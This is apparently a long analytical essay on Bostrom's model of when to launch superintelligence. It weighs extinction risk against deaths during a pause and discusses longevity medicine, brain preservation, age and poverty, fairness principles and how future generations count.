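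In the earlier timing model, people get their 40 years if a pause becomes permanent. Suppose that today's risk is 50%, that it falls by 10% a year, and that death rates rise as the population ages. Launching now then gives people 700 years on average, and pausing for the best length of time gives them about 1,090. The pause is worth trying unless it has more than a 37% chance of becoming permanent. If today's risk is 20% instead, launching now gives 1,120 years and the best pause gives 1,199, so a 7% chance of permanence would cancel the benefit.

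The danger of a permanent pause is a strong objection when the risk is moderate but a fairly weak one when the risk is high. A fixed end date would help in both cases, as long as people believed it would be kept.

### The case for stopping anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known advocates of a halt, think the risk is much higher than 50%. They write in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Under assumptions like theirs, long delays are best even in Bostrom's own simple model. If the risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35 years. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years, and if it doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to launch.

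His two-phase model gives much shorter pauses even at 99%, none longer than 6.3 years. If superintelligence were possible today, a launch after 6.3 years would still have a 31–40% chance of killing everyone. People launch then anyway because Bostrom assumes that safety progress drops to 2% a year at that point, so waiting longer would gain little. Someone who thinks that today's techniques can't work, but that different ones might in 30 years, would reject this assumption.

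Others who want a halt don't claim that disaster is nearly certain. Bostrom describes them as arguing that it would be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

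Like Bostrom's safety-testing rule, the statement makes the launch depend on evidence instead of a date, but it sets a much higher standard and also requires public consent. Suppose scientists would agree to call a launch safe once the risk fell to 1%. If superintelligence were possible now and the risk were 50%, reaching 1% would take about 140 years on Bostrom's schedule, so almost nobody alive today would live to see the launch. If research kept removing 10% of the remaining risk each year after the windfall, instead of slowing to 2%, it would take 32 years, and nearly two-thirds of people alive today would live to see it.

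## What if medicine could keep people alive without superintelligence?

People alive today would have much less reason to hurry superintelligence if medicine could keep them alive without it. Bostrom writes that an effective anti-ageing treatment could delay the best launch date "considerably".

Suppose ordinary medicine had already cut the yearly death rate from 2.5% (m0) to 0.07% (m1), the rate expected after a successful launch, and that life after launch would be no better than before. Launching would then be like playing Russian roulette, because it would add a risk of death without any benefit. The launch-now threshold would be zero at any discount rate, so people should wait as long as any risk remained.

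A launch is still worth something if it makes life better. These are the results when the catastrophe risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, from the same formulas as before:

| Discount rate and life after launch | Threshold at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait | Threshold at a 0.07% death rate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same quality | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 0% | Never launch |
| None, twice as good | 18.9% | 9.2 years | 0.3% | 47 years |
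| 1.5%, twice as good | 22.1% | 7.7 years | 6.5% | 19 years |
| 3%, twice as good | 24.7% | 6.7 years | 11.3% | 14 years |

People who don't discount the future can wait almost half a century, because a better life is worth just as much to them if it starts later. Impatient people would still launch superintelligence fairly early, but at less than half the risk they would accept today.

### Death rates that change during the pause

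Bostrom tests this in his two-phase model by changing the death rate at the moment when superintelligence becomes possible. It either falls to 0.07% or doubles to 5%. These are some of the best pauses when research removes 10% of the risk per year before the pause:

| Superintelligence possible | Risk today | Death rate unchanged, 3% discounting | Doubled, 3% | Collapsed, 3% | Collapsed, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
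| Now | 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Now | 50% | 4.1 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Now | 80% | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 8.9 years | 22.5 years |
| In 5 years | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.1 years | 6.3 years |
| In 20 years | 50% | 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

Bostrom gives two reasons why the collapse in death rates has a limited effect at 3% discounting. Most of the safety gains still come early in the pause, and people are still impatient. A year's delay would reduce the value of a successful launch to them by 3.0%, compared with 5.4% now.

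The last column changes the discount rate as well as the death rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the unchanged case. Bostrom gives no results for a 1.5% discount rate with the death rate unchanged. By the formula, the lower discount rate has little effect while people are dying at 2.5% a year, but a large effect once the death rate falls below that.

He thinks a sharp rise in deaths is more likely than a sharp fall around that time. AI close to human level could help people make bioweapons or drone swarms, or raise tensions enough to start a major war. New medicines, by contrast, have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He calls the effect of a doubling "fairly modest", even though an extra 2.5% a year is about 200 million more deaths in the first year, more than in all of the Second World War.

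Shortening the pause is the right response to such a disaster only if launching superintelligence would end it. If the deaths came from misuse of AI that companies had already released, restricting that AI might save more people than launching a stronger one.

### A breakthrough that people can see coming

An expected fall in the death rate can change the best launch date before the fall happens. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when AI would be much safer. About as many people would die during that wait as now die in nine and a half years, since the death rate would stay at its current level for five years and then be a tenth of that for 45.

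A case from the simpler timing model shows why. If launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, and people can expect 1,121 years of life. Now suppose they know that the death rate will fall by 90% five years from now. If they wait 24 years, they can launch at a risk of 1.7% and expect about 1,180 years. The first five years of waiting are as deadly as before, but the next 19 are so much safer that the whole wait is worthwhile.

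In this case, waiting for the breakthrough is better only if it's no more than about seven years away. If it's further off, too many people die before it arrives, and launching superintelligence after eight months is still better. With the rising death rate, the limit is about 14 years.

### How likely is a breakthrough?

Bostrom's paper doesn't answer this question. DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that Bostrom models safety progress with eight scenarios and a system of tests but never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. The main results therefore treat that chance as close to zero. DaystarEld thought this made the paper's point of view less like that of everyone alive today and more like that of someone over 60 with cancer and no family.

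DaystarEld was asking how likely death rates are to fall. A defender of the paper pointed to the tables on falling death rates, but those show what would happen if the rates fell, not how likely that is.

Bostrom's reply gave no number, but he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait. He said this progress had been slow so far, and expensive treatments might not reach enough people to matter globally. AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he counted as another reason to pause as late as possible. He also mentioned the danger of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the wait. He thought that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, their interests would favour much slower and more cautious AI development.

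Adding the missing probability to the simple timing model is easy. Let λ be the yearly chance of a breakthrough that cuts everyone's death rate to 0.07%. Without discounting, and with no change in the quality of life, the threshold becomes

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r + λ)

The chance of a breakthrough is simply added to the rate of safety progress, r. This makes sense because a breakthrough gives people the long life without the launch risk, which is as good for them as removing the risk. A 25% chance within 20 years corresponds to a λ of about 1.4% a year. If risk falls by 10% a year and no breakthrough has come yet, the best waits are:

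| Chance of a breakthrough within 20 years | From 20% risk, constant death rate | From 50%, constant | From 20%, rising death rate | From 50%, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 8.3 years | 14.8 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 9.7 years | 8.6 years | 15.1 years |
| 25% | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | 9.1 years | 15.6 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 11.6 years | 10.1 years | 16.6 years |
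| 90% | 6.7 years | 15.4 years | 13.1 years | 19.6 years |

DaystarEld is right that the model should include the chance that medicine could keep people alive without superintelligence. With safety progress this fast, a one-in-four chance adds only about a year to the best wait, but it matters much more when safety progress is slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year and death rates rise with age, the same chance lengthens the best wait from 7 years to about 22.

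It also weakens the now-or-never result. If the same yearly chance continued indefinitely, people could expect about 537 years of life without a launch, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 62%. This is generous to medicine, since it assumes the treatment reaches everyone at once and works as well as anything superintelligence could provide.

Research is a long way from that. Scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported in *Nature Aging* in 2025 that combining two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, made mice live about 30% longer. Nobody knows whether the combination would have a similar effect in people, and a trial that measured human lifespans would take decades. Even partial success would justify a somewhat longer wait, though. If medicine raised people's average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, the best wait with a starting risk of 50%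 would rise from 9.4 years to about 13.

AI-designed drugs have reached patients, but only for particular diseases. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 ml of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost an average of 20 ml. This is encouraging for people with that disease, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps them live longer.

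### Would the money do more in longevity research?

In the 2025 discussion where Habryka described the one-percentage-point rule, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed paying for longevity research directly. He estimated that the AI industry spends about $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research gets far less than $10 billion. He asked whether anyone seriously thought that $200 billion a year would do less for longevity if it went into longevity research, which carries almost no risk of extinction, than if it went into AI.

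Habryka guessed that AGI would be a much better investment than general biomedical research for someone who cared only about longevity, because humanity isn't good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither of them offered evidence about what the extra money would achieve.

Even if Habryka is right about this, Miller's proposal could still be better for people alive today, because longevity research only has to extend life more than AI would after accounting for the chance that AI kills everyone. In the model above, with a 50% risk and a constant death rate, a 50% chance of a breakthrough within 20 years raises life expectancy from 910 years to about 1,010. Safety research would have to remove 16% of the risk each year, instead of 10%, to do as much good.

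The harder problem is that nobody controls the $200 billion. Investors put it into AI because they expect to earn it back, and they wouldn't necessarily fund longevity research if someone stopped them from investing in AI. A government could spend more on ageing without touching AI investment, but the risk from AI would remain.

### Preserving the brain

Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Several readers asked why Bostrom's paper doesn't mention it. One argued that anyone who would accept a high risk of an AI catastrophe for a small chance of a very long life should also accept a high risk that cryonics fails. A failed superintelligence launch kills everyone, while failed cryonics only leaves someone dead who had already died.

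Bostrom answered that existing methods had a "somewhat decent chance" of being good enough, and perhaps had been for decades, yet hardly anyone used them. He thought the social obstacles were formidable, and that the prospect of being cut off from everyone they know also put people off.

Recent evidence suggests the technical obstacles are serious too. Aurelia Song's company Nectome preserves brains by using chemicals to fix their structure in place, then cooling them. Song (2026) reports in *Less Dead* that the process has to begin within 12 minutes of death, so Nectome will only accept people who plan a medically assisted death. Nobody can yet revive a preserved person. Song hoped to start preserving people in 2026.

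In a follow-up, *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund*, Song describes a pig's brain, preserved after death, in which researchers could apparently still trace the connections between neurons. They couldn't do this in the best human brain Song had preserved, from a man who had been dead for about 90 minutes. Song has a product to sell, but this result counts against the older methods and shows that Nectome hadn't yet matched its animal results in a person.

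Others have had similar difficulties. McKenzie (2025) pumped preservative through the brains of 77 human donors after death and found it hard to get consistently good results. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with the nerve disease ALS who asked a German university hospital to preserve her brain. Doctors could not begin until 20 hours after her death because of legal procedures following her assisted suicide. Some synapses were still visible, but the tissue was badly damaged.

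It isn't clear how much damage would rule out recovery, since a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct what today's researchers can't trace. German and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which American physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information for a possible recovery. They also cite a 2014 survey in which 22% of Germans said they would consider cryonics for themselves.

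The timing model can show how much these numbers matter. Suppose that preserved people can be revived only after a successful launch, and then live as long as everyone else. With a constant death rate and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best waits are:

| Share of dying people preserved | Chance that preservation works | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 9.4 years |
| 22% | 25.5% | 10 years |
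| Everyone | 25.5% | 12.5 years |
| Everyone | 80% | 30 years |

Bostrom's point about uptake is therefore a good answer for the population as a whole. Even if people everywhere signed up at the rate at which Germans say they would consider it, the best date would move by only about seven months. But the point doesn't work for an individual, who can sign up regardless of what others do and would then have less to lose from a delay.

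Policy could also raise the low uptake. German and colleagues propose that hospitals offer assisted dying, organ donation and brain preservation as one planned procedure, which would remove most of the delay. The law in Germany doesn't currently allow the full version. Even where it was legal, the procedure would help only people who chose an assisted death, and most dying people do not.

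## Do the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want it sooner?

The best date for superintelligence to arrive differs among people alive today. An 80-year-old can expect to live another 8.5 years and a 20-year-old another 57, according to GeoRank, a website that publishes life tables based on United Nations data.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters by converting each person's remaining years into a constant yearly chance of dying. If safety research removes 10% of the catastrophe risk per year, someone with 60 years left should want superintelligence launched at once only if the risk is below 13%. The threshold rises to about 48% for someone with 10 years left and 90% for a patient with one year left.

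The thresholds are much lower if we use the death rates that people face now. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so their threshold is zero. They will need the new medicine eventually, but they lose almost nothing by getting it a year later.

These are the results by age, using worldwide averages. All the results by age in this section are the reference's own calculations.

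| Age | Years left | Threshold, constant hazard | Threshold, today's death rate | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 14% | 0.5% | 22 years | 27 years |
| 30 | 48 | 16% | 1% | 18 years | 23 years |
| 40 | 39 | 19% | 2% | 13 years | 18 years |
| 50 | 30 | 24% | 4% | 9 years | 14 years |
| 60 | 22 | 30% | 8% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 70 | 14.5 | 39% | 18% | 7 months | 6 years |
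| 80 | 8.5 | 52% | 36% | None | 2 years |

The two thresholds differ because assuming a constant death rate overstates the risk of dying soon. It gives a 20-year-old a 1.7% chance of dying this year, when the real chance is about 0.1%. The gap is smaller for an 80-year-old, whose risk is already high. The best waits in the table are a better guide than either threshold because they are calculated with death rates that rise with age.

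Age matters much less in a now-or-never choice. An 80-year-old should accept a risk of up to 99%, and a 20-year-old up to 96%.

All of this assumes that superintelligence would make old people young again, and the old have the strongest reason to hurry only if it does. If it could stop ageing but not reverse it, an 80-year-old would still face a 6% chance of death every year and live about 17 more years on average. Their now-or-never limit would fall to 49%, while a 30-year-old's would still be above 90%.

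### Illness and poverty

Illness and poverty can raise the risk worth taking, because both can shorten the time a person has left and make that time worse. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

Quality of life hardly changes the best date unless people discount the future, so how long they have left to live matters more. With Bostrom's constant death rate, a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk, someone whose life would become four times as good should wait 5.0 years, compared with 6.7 for someone whose life would become twice as good.

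The argument that the poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner assumes that they would get the new medicine. Bostrom mentions that the citizens of a leading country might benefit more than others, but does not analyze this. If a poor person had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment, their best wait for superintelligence, without discounting, would rise from 9.4 years to about 11.5.

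Life expectancy at birth is 85 years in Japan and 55 in Nigeria. Part of this gap comes from deaths in childhood, since about 14% of Nigerian newborns die before they turn 15, as The Guardian Nigeria's *What Is the Life Expectancy in Nigeria?* reports. But the gap is still large among adults. At age 30, people can expect to live about 56 more years in Japan and 37 in Nigeria, according to GeoRank.

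Populations in poor countries are also much younger, so the average person there might have more years left than the average person in a rich country. Bostrom writes that the gap narrows but "does not close, let alone reverse". He seems to be wrong about Japan and Nigeria. The median age is about 18 in Nigeria and about 49 in Japan. An 18-year-old in Nigeria has roughly 47 years left, while a 49-year-old in Japan has about 37.

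Death rates support the same conclusion, since Europe's is higher than Africa's. The launch-now thresholds are about 9% for Europe and 6% for Africa. So although a poor person has more reason to hurry than a rich person of the same age, poor countries don't necessarily have more reason to hurry than rich ones.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think a given benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live long enough to see a safer launch.

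Prioritarianism is separate from the idea that extra years or money do less for people who already have plenty. Bostrom's example is a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred dollars might help them as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

To see how much priority changes the date, take a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who face a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year:

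| Launch after | Catastrophe risk at launch | Chance that the 30-year-old lives to see it succeed | Chance that the 70-year-old does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 years | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 9 years | 19% | 79% | 59% |
| 15 years | 10% | 87% | 43% |
| 23 years | 4% | 89% | 14% |

The best wait is about nine years if both people count equally, and a little under eight if the 70-year-old counts double. Even a strong priority for the old moves the date by less than two years in this case, because the equal-weight date already suits the 70-year-old fairly well.

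It's also unclear that the old are the ones who are worse off. Bostrom discusses four ways to judge this by lifespan:

| What makes someone better off | Who gets priority | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | People who will die youngest | Earlier in rich countries, according to Bostrom, but unclear in poor ones |
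| Reaching about seventy | People who may die before then | Much later |

He rejects counting only the years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old has lived less, but it's hard to believe that this gives them a stronger claim to the drug.

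Counting total years treats the two as equals, which seems right. But Bostrom's claim that this favours an earlier launch in rich countries depends on his forecast that today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress, leaving people around 80 with the shortest total lives. At today's death rates, though, a newborn worldwide can expect to live to 74, a 30-year-old to 78 and an 80-year-old to 88.5, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of dying younger. Medical progress would have to add more than ten years to the 30-year-old's life before the 80-year-old counted as worse off. However, if people expect a breakthrough in longevity, those who will die just before it are very unlucky by comparison, and giving them priority would favour an earlier launch.

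Economists have studied a similar question for ordinary safety policy. In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) calculated the social value of reducing a person's risk of death, given their lifetime income and risks. In a simulation with American survival rates and incomes, giving moderate priority to the worse off put the young first and made income irrelevant. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument, since a standard form of prioritarianism favours neither the old nor the poor here. The simulation doesn't include rejuvenation, which would give an 80-year-old as many extra years as anyone else. But a 30-year-old who dies has still had much less life than an 80-year-old.

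### Is seventy years enough?

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is bad for a person, but living much longer does them little good. On this view, the launch should come considerably later. Under a strict version, and with no improvement in the quality of life, a launch could benefit a 30-year-old only by raising their chance of reaching 70, which is already 76%. In a now-or-never choice, they should accept a risk of at most about 6%, instead of 97%. People over 70 would have nothing to gain or lose from a launch.

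Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what usually comes with it. Old people today often face illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of their independence, so further years under those conditions may understandably seem less attractive. He sees no reason why a year of life should stop being valuable at 71 if people had their health back and their friends and family could expect to live on with them.

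He adds that many old people want more time even as things are, and cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998). The researchers asked 414 patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. On average, patients considered 9.7 months in excellent health as good as 12 months in their current health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. But 6% preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

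The study is good evidence that most of these patients didn't think their time was worthless. The patients compared only time and health in their own old age, so the study doesn't show that a year at 84 is worth as much as a year at 30. *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the sample left out terminally ill people.

Other old people have been more willing to give up time. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) found that a national sample of older Americans valued ten years in imperfect health about as much as 6.9 years in perfect health. *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences* (Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues, 1999) found that, among 17,707 outpatients, the older ones valued their current health less, mostly because it was worse. That fits Bostrom's explanation. But *A note on the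 relationship between age and health-related quality of life* (Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports that when British people rated the same hypothetical illnesses, the oldest gave them lower values than younger people did, so age may have some effect of its own.

A stronger argument for seventy years is based on fairness and doesn't require later years to be worth less. In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) describes a "fair innings", a span of perhaps seventy years that everyone should have an equal chance to reach, with any years beyond that a bonus. Dying is a misfortune for anyone who wants to live, but someone who dies young also misses years that the old have already had. Applied to superintelligence, this means that an 80-year-old can't fairly ask a 30-year-old to risk not reaching seventy so that the 80-year-old can live decades longer.

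Harris also raises the objection that if a 70-year-old should give way to a 40-year-old, the 40-year-old should apparently give way to a 30-year-old, and so on down to the youngest. His answer is to use the principle only when the difference is obvious and it's impossible to save everyone. Otherwise, he thinks everyone who wants to live has an equal claim, however long they have left. According to Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, Harris later rejected the fair innings argument completely.

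In *Against “Saving Lives”*, Chappell objects to this kind of equality because saving a life only extends it, and some extensions are much longer than others. The dispute hardly matters in Bostrom's model, since everyone who survives a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years.

The health economist Alan Williams, whom Bostrom cites alongside Harris, measured a fair innings by the quality of a person's years as well as their number. By that measure, a 75-year-old who has been ill since childhood may not yet have had a fair innings. So even a principle that favours the young overall would give some old people a claim to an earlier arrival of superintelligence.

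The fair innings argument supports a longer wait, but not an indefinite one, because waiting also deprives some people of their fair innings. At today's death rates, 29% of newborns would die before 70. Suppose that half of the 62 million people who die each year are under 70, and that only their deaths count. A year's delay then means 31 million deaths, while each percentage point of catastrophe risk means about 75 million expected deaths, because more than nine in ten people are under 70. Another year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if all deaths count.

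### Parents and children

An old person may want to delay the launch for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents and may want it sooner for their sake, so he expects the two effects to be "roughly a wash".

Suppose the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old in the example above are child and parent. If each considers only their own life expectancy, the child wants to wait 23 years and the parent six. If each cares about the other as much as about themselves, both want to wait about nine years, which is 14 years less than before for the child and only three years more for the parent. If each cares half as much about the other as about themselves, the child wants to wait between 11 and 12 years, and the parent about eight.

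Bostrom is right about the total, because equal love between parent and child adds the same weight to each one's interests, and the best compromise stays at nine years. But love does change the dates people would ask for. The young move much further toward the date the old prefer than the old move toward theirs, because a long wait would very probably kill the parent, while an early launch lowers the child's chances by less. Middle-aged people who care about both a child and a parent also end up wanting an earlier date. A 50-year-old with a 20-year-old child and an 80-year-old parent would wait 14 years for their own sake, but only about eight if they counted all three people's interests equally.

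The result changes if parents care more about their children than their children care about them. In the extreme case, the parent cares equally about both of them, the child cares only about themselves, and adding up their wishes gives a wait of between 11 and 12 years.

Relatives can also misjudge what old people want. In the study by Tsevat and colleagues, the people who would make decisions for the patients, mostly spouses or adult children, tended to overestimate how much time the patients would give up for better health. One in five misjudged this by at least three months out of twelve.

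Bostrom points out that giving priority to the old would also give extra weight to everything they care about, including their grandchildren, and so would slightly favour a later date.

### One date for everyone

Everyone gets the same launch date, so it will be bad for some people. How bad depends on how the date is chosen.

The wait that maximizes everyone's combined life expectancy is about 15 years if the risk starts at 50%, using the rising death rate for the whole population. A majority vote would give a later date. If everyone alive voted and cared only about their own life expectancy, the median voter would be a little over 30 and would want to wait about 22 years. No other date could win a majority against that one, because everyone younger would vote against an earlier launch and everyone older against a later one. If only adults voted, the median voter would be over 40 and would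 want to wait 18 years or slightly less.

The vote produces a later launch date because it counts everyone equally, however much they have at stake. Launching after 23 years instead of six raises the 30-year-old's chance of living to see a successful launch by 16 percentage points and lowers the 70-year-old's by 47. The young outnumber the old, so they would win the vote even though each of them gains less from the delay than each old person loses.

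Another option is to protect whoever has the most to lose. In terms of chances, that is the 70-year-old, and the best wait would be about six years. But launching then would carry a 27% risk of killing everyone, including billions of people who haven't yet lived seventy years. Someone who accepts the fair innings argument would say that the young have the most to lose and would choose a much later date. Protecting whoever has the most to lose therefore doesn't settle when to launch, because people disagree about who that is.

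Adding up life expectancies is the most defensible of these rules if only years of life matter, because it counts both how many people a date affects and how much it affects them. But it can favor a date that does little for some people. If the launch came 15 years from now, fewer than half of today's 70-year-olds and hardly any of today's 90-year-olds would live to see it succeed.

Even for people in late middle age, waiting is better in the model when the risk is high. At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait for a 58-year-old is between ten and eleven years. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the push to accelerate it abhorrent.

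## How does the answer change when newborns and future generations count?

The analysis so far has counted only people alive today. But about 130 million babies are born each year, so if the launch is 15 years away, nearly two billion people who don't exist yet will be alive at launch.

In the 2025 discussion where Habryka described the one-percentage-point rule, another participant noticed that "only the 8 billion people alive now matter" is ambiguous. Suppose that something people do in 2025 is certain to wipe out humanity in 2035. The loss could be:

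- everyone who is alive in both years
- everyone alive in 2035, including children under ten
- everyone alive in 2035, plus the children they would have had and those children's children, perhaps with less weight for later generations

The participant had assumed that people who care only about the living would include children born before superintelligence arrives, and guessed that few would leave them out. Preventing a birth seems different from killing a child who has been born. In Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, the person-affecting utilitarian has obligations to people alive now and to those who will come to exist.

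### Everyone alive at launch

Counting these children makes a longer wait worthwhile. The death rate of the people alive today rises from 0.77% to 1.3% by year 15, because nobody joins the group as it ages. But if births keep the whole population's mix of ages about the same, its death rate stays at 0.77% and the launch-now threshold stays at 6.2%. (The world's population is ageing, so both numbers are a little too low.) With safety improving by 10% a year, the best wait is then 20 years instead of 15 from a 50% risk, and 11 instead of 8 from a 20% risk. The calculation counts the babies only as people whom a launch could kill or save, and gives no credit for bringing them into existence.

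A government could arrive at the same date without intending to. Suppose it always chooses the date that is best for people alive at the time and ignores anyone not yet born. This is how its plan changes if the risk starts at 50%:

| Years from now | Catastrophe risk | Further wait that is best for people then alive | Planned launch, in years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14.8 years | 14.8 |
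| 5 | 30% | 11.0 years | 16.0 |
| 10 | 17% | 7.3 years | 17.3 |
| 14.8 | 10.5% | 3.7 years | 18.5 |
| 19.8 | 6.2% | None | 19.8 |

The date slips by five years. Each time the government reconsiders, some old people have died and babies have taken their place, so the people it now counts can wait longer. Bostrom's simplest timing model avoids this problem because its death rate is the same at every age.

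The delays in this example stop because the risk keeps falling. They would last much longer if people of the same age always decided. Today's 30-year-olds would want to wait 23 years, but if each year's 30-year-olds made the decision anew, nobody would launch until the risk fell to about 1%, which takes 37 years. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body that can choose the date freely.

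### Which future people count?

Philosophers have several versions of the person-affecting view. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, sorts most of them by whom they treat as "extra", meaning that this person's welfare doesn't matter in the usual way. They disagree about a child born ten years from now:

| View | Who is extra | Does the child count today? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who don't exist yet | No |
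| Actualism | People who never actually exist | Yes, if the child will in fact be born |
| Necessitarianism | People whose existence depends on the choice | Almost certainly not |
| Comparativism | People who exist in only one of the two outcomes compared | Only if both outcomes include the child |
| Harm minimisation | People in an outcome, if they are missing from the other one | Yes, if the launch kills the child and another choice would have given the same child a longer life |

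Of the children not yet born, necessitarianism counts only those who will be born whatever anyone decides about AI, and there are hardly any. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, and a small change in the parents' lives can change which ones meet. According to *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), almost anything people do will soon change the identities of everyone born afterwards. Delaying superintelligence would affect jobs, news and daily routines all over the world, so before long the newborns would be different people from those born after an early launch.

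This leads to the non-identity problem. Beckstead, in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, quotes a version of Derek Parfit's best-known example. A community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. If it had conserved them, different people would have been born later, and the people who suffer would never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the community therefore seems to have harmed nobody. Yet most people think it should have conserved the resources.

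A hurried launch could work the same way. Suppose it left people in 2150 with lives that were poor but worth living, while a careful launch ten years later would have led to different people with excellent lives. On what Thornley calls a narrow view, a launch can harm these future people only if the same people exist in both outcomes, so the hurried launch has no victims among them. A wide view pairs each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, and favours the careful launch because the counterparts are better off. But if the hurried launch kills everyone, neither view counts the missing generations as a loss, because there is nobody left to pair them with.

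Beckstead argues that improving life for 100 times as many future people is 100 times as important, whatever one thinks about creating extra people. If that is right, someone who is neutral about extinction can still think the far future matters enormously, because launching superintelligence could determine how good life is for everyone who comes later.

Thornley also describes asymmetric views, on which future happiness is no reason to create someone, but future misery is a reason not to. On these views, if a launch might lead to lives worse than death, the possible misery of every future generation counts against it. Even a very small chance of such lives could then outweigh everything that people alive today stand to gain.

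### Ten million years of delay

*Astronomical Waste* starts with an apparent argument for speed. Bostrom assumes that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If the stars powered computers that ran simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

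Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed to a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, because galaxies last for billions of years. He says that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is worth the same, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future's value, while a one-point risk of extinction loses a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay.

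The essay's answer is less simple for a person-affecting utilitarian, who has to balance the danger of extinction against the danger that people alive today will die of old age before space is settled. It concludes that they should put more emphasis on speed. If nobody alive today will see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, and preventing it is comparable in importance to ending poverty and disease. But Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance to the breakthroughs that would let some living people survive that long. Those people could gain billions of years of experience, and either extinction or death from old age would deprive them of it.

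In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate when most of what a living person can expect from life lies more than a century away. Someone who kept the death rate of a 30-year-old American, 0.13% a year, would live for about 770 more years on average. At that rate, an 8% chance of getting a treatment that stopped ageing would be enough to put most of their expected future beyond the next century. For the far future to matter at least 10,000 times as much as the next century, the yearly risk of death would have to be below one in a million, even if the treatment were certain to work.

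So a person-affecting view can give great weight to the far future, but this hardly changes the best date. Someone who might live for a million years would lose those years either in a failed launch or by dying of cancer a year before a successful one. Likewise, replacing 1,400 years with endless life in the earlier calculation raised the launch-now threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

Copying minds could be an exception. *Person affecting views may be dominated* points out that if one person could become many people who all counted as already existing, a few survivors could become an enormous population. The deaths of everyone else during a delay would then matter much less than the risk of extinction. This depends on a disputed theory of personal identity. Under another theory, the person who is copied dies.

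### When only humanity's survival counts

A safer launch would be worth a delay of ten million years, but that doesn't mean anyone should wait that long. Safety work might take only decades, and humanity faces other dangers in the meantime.

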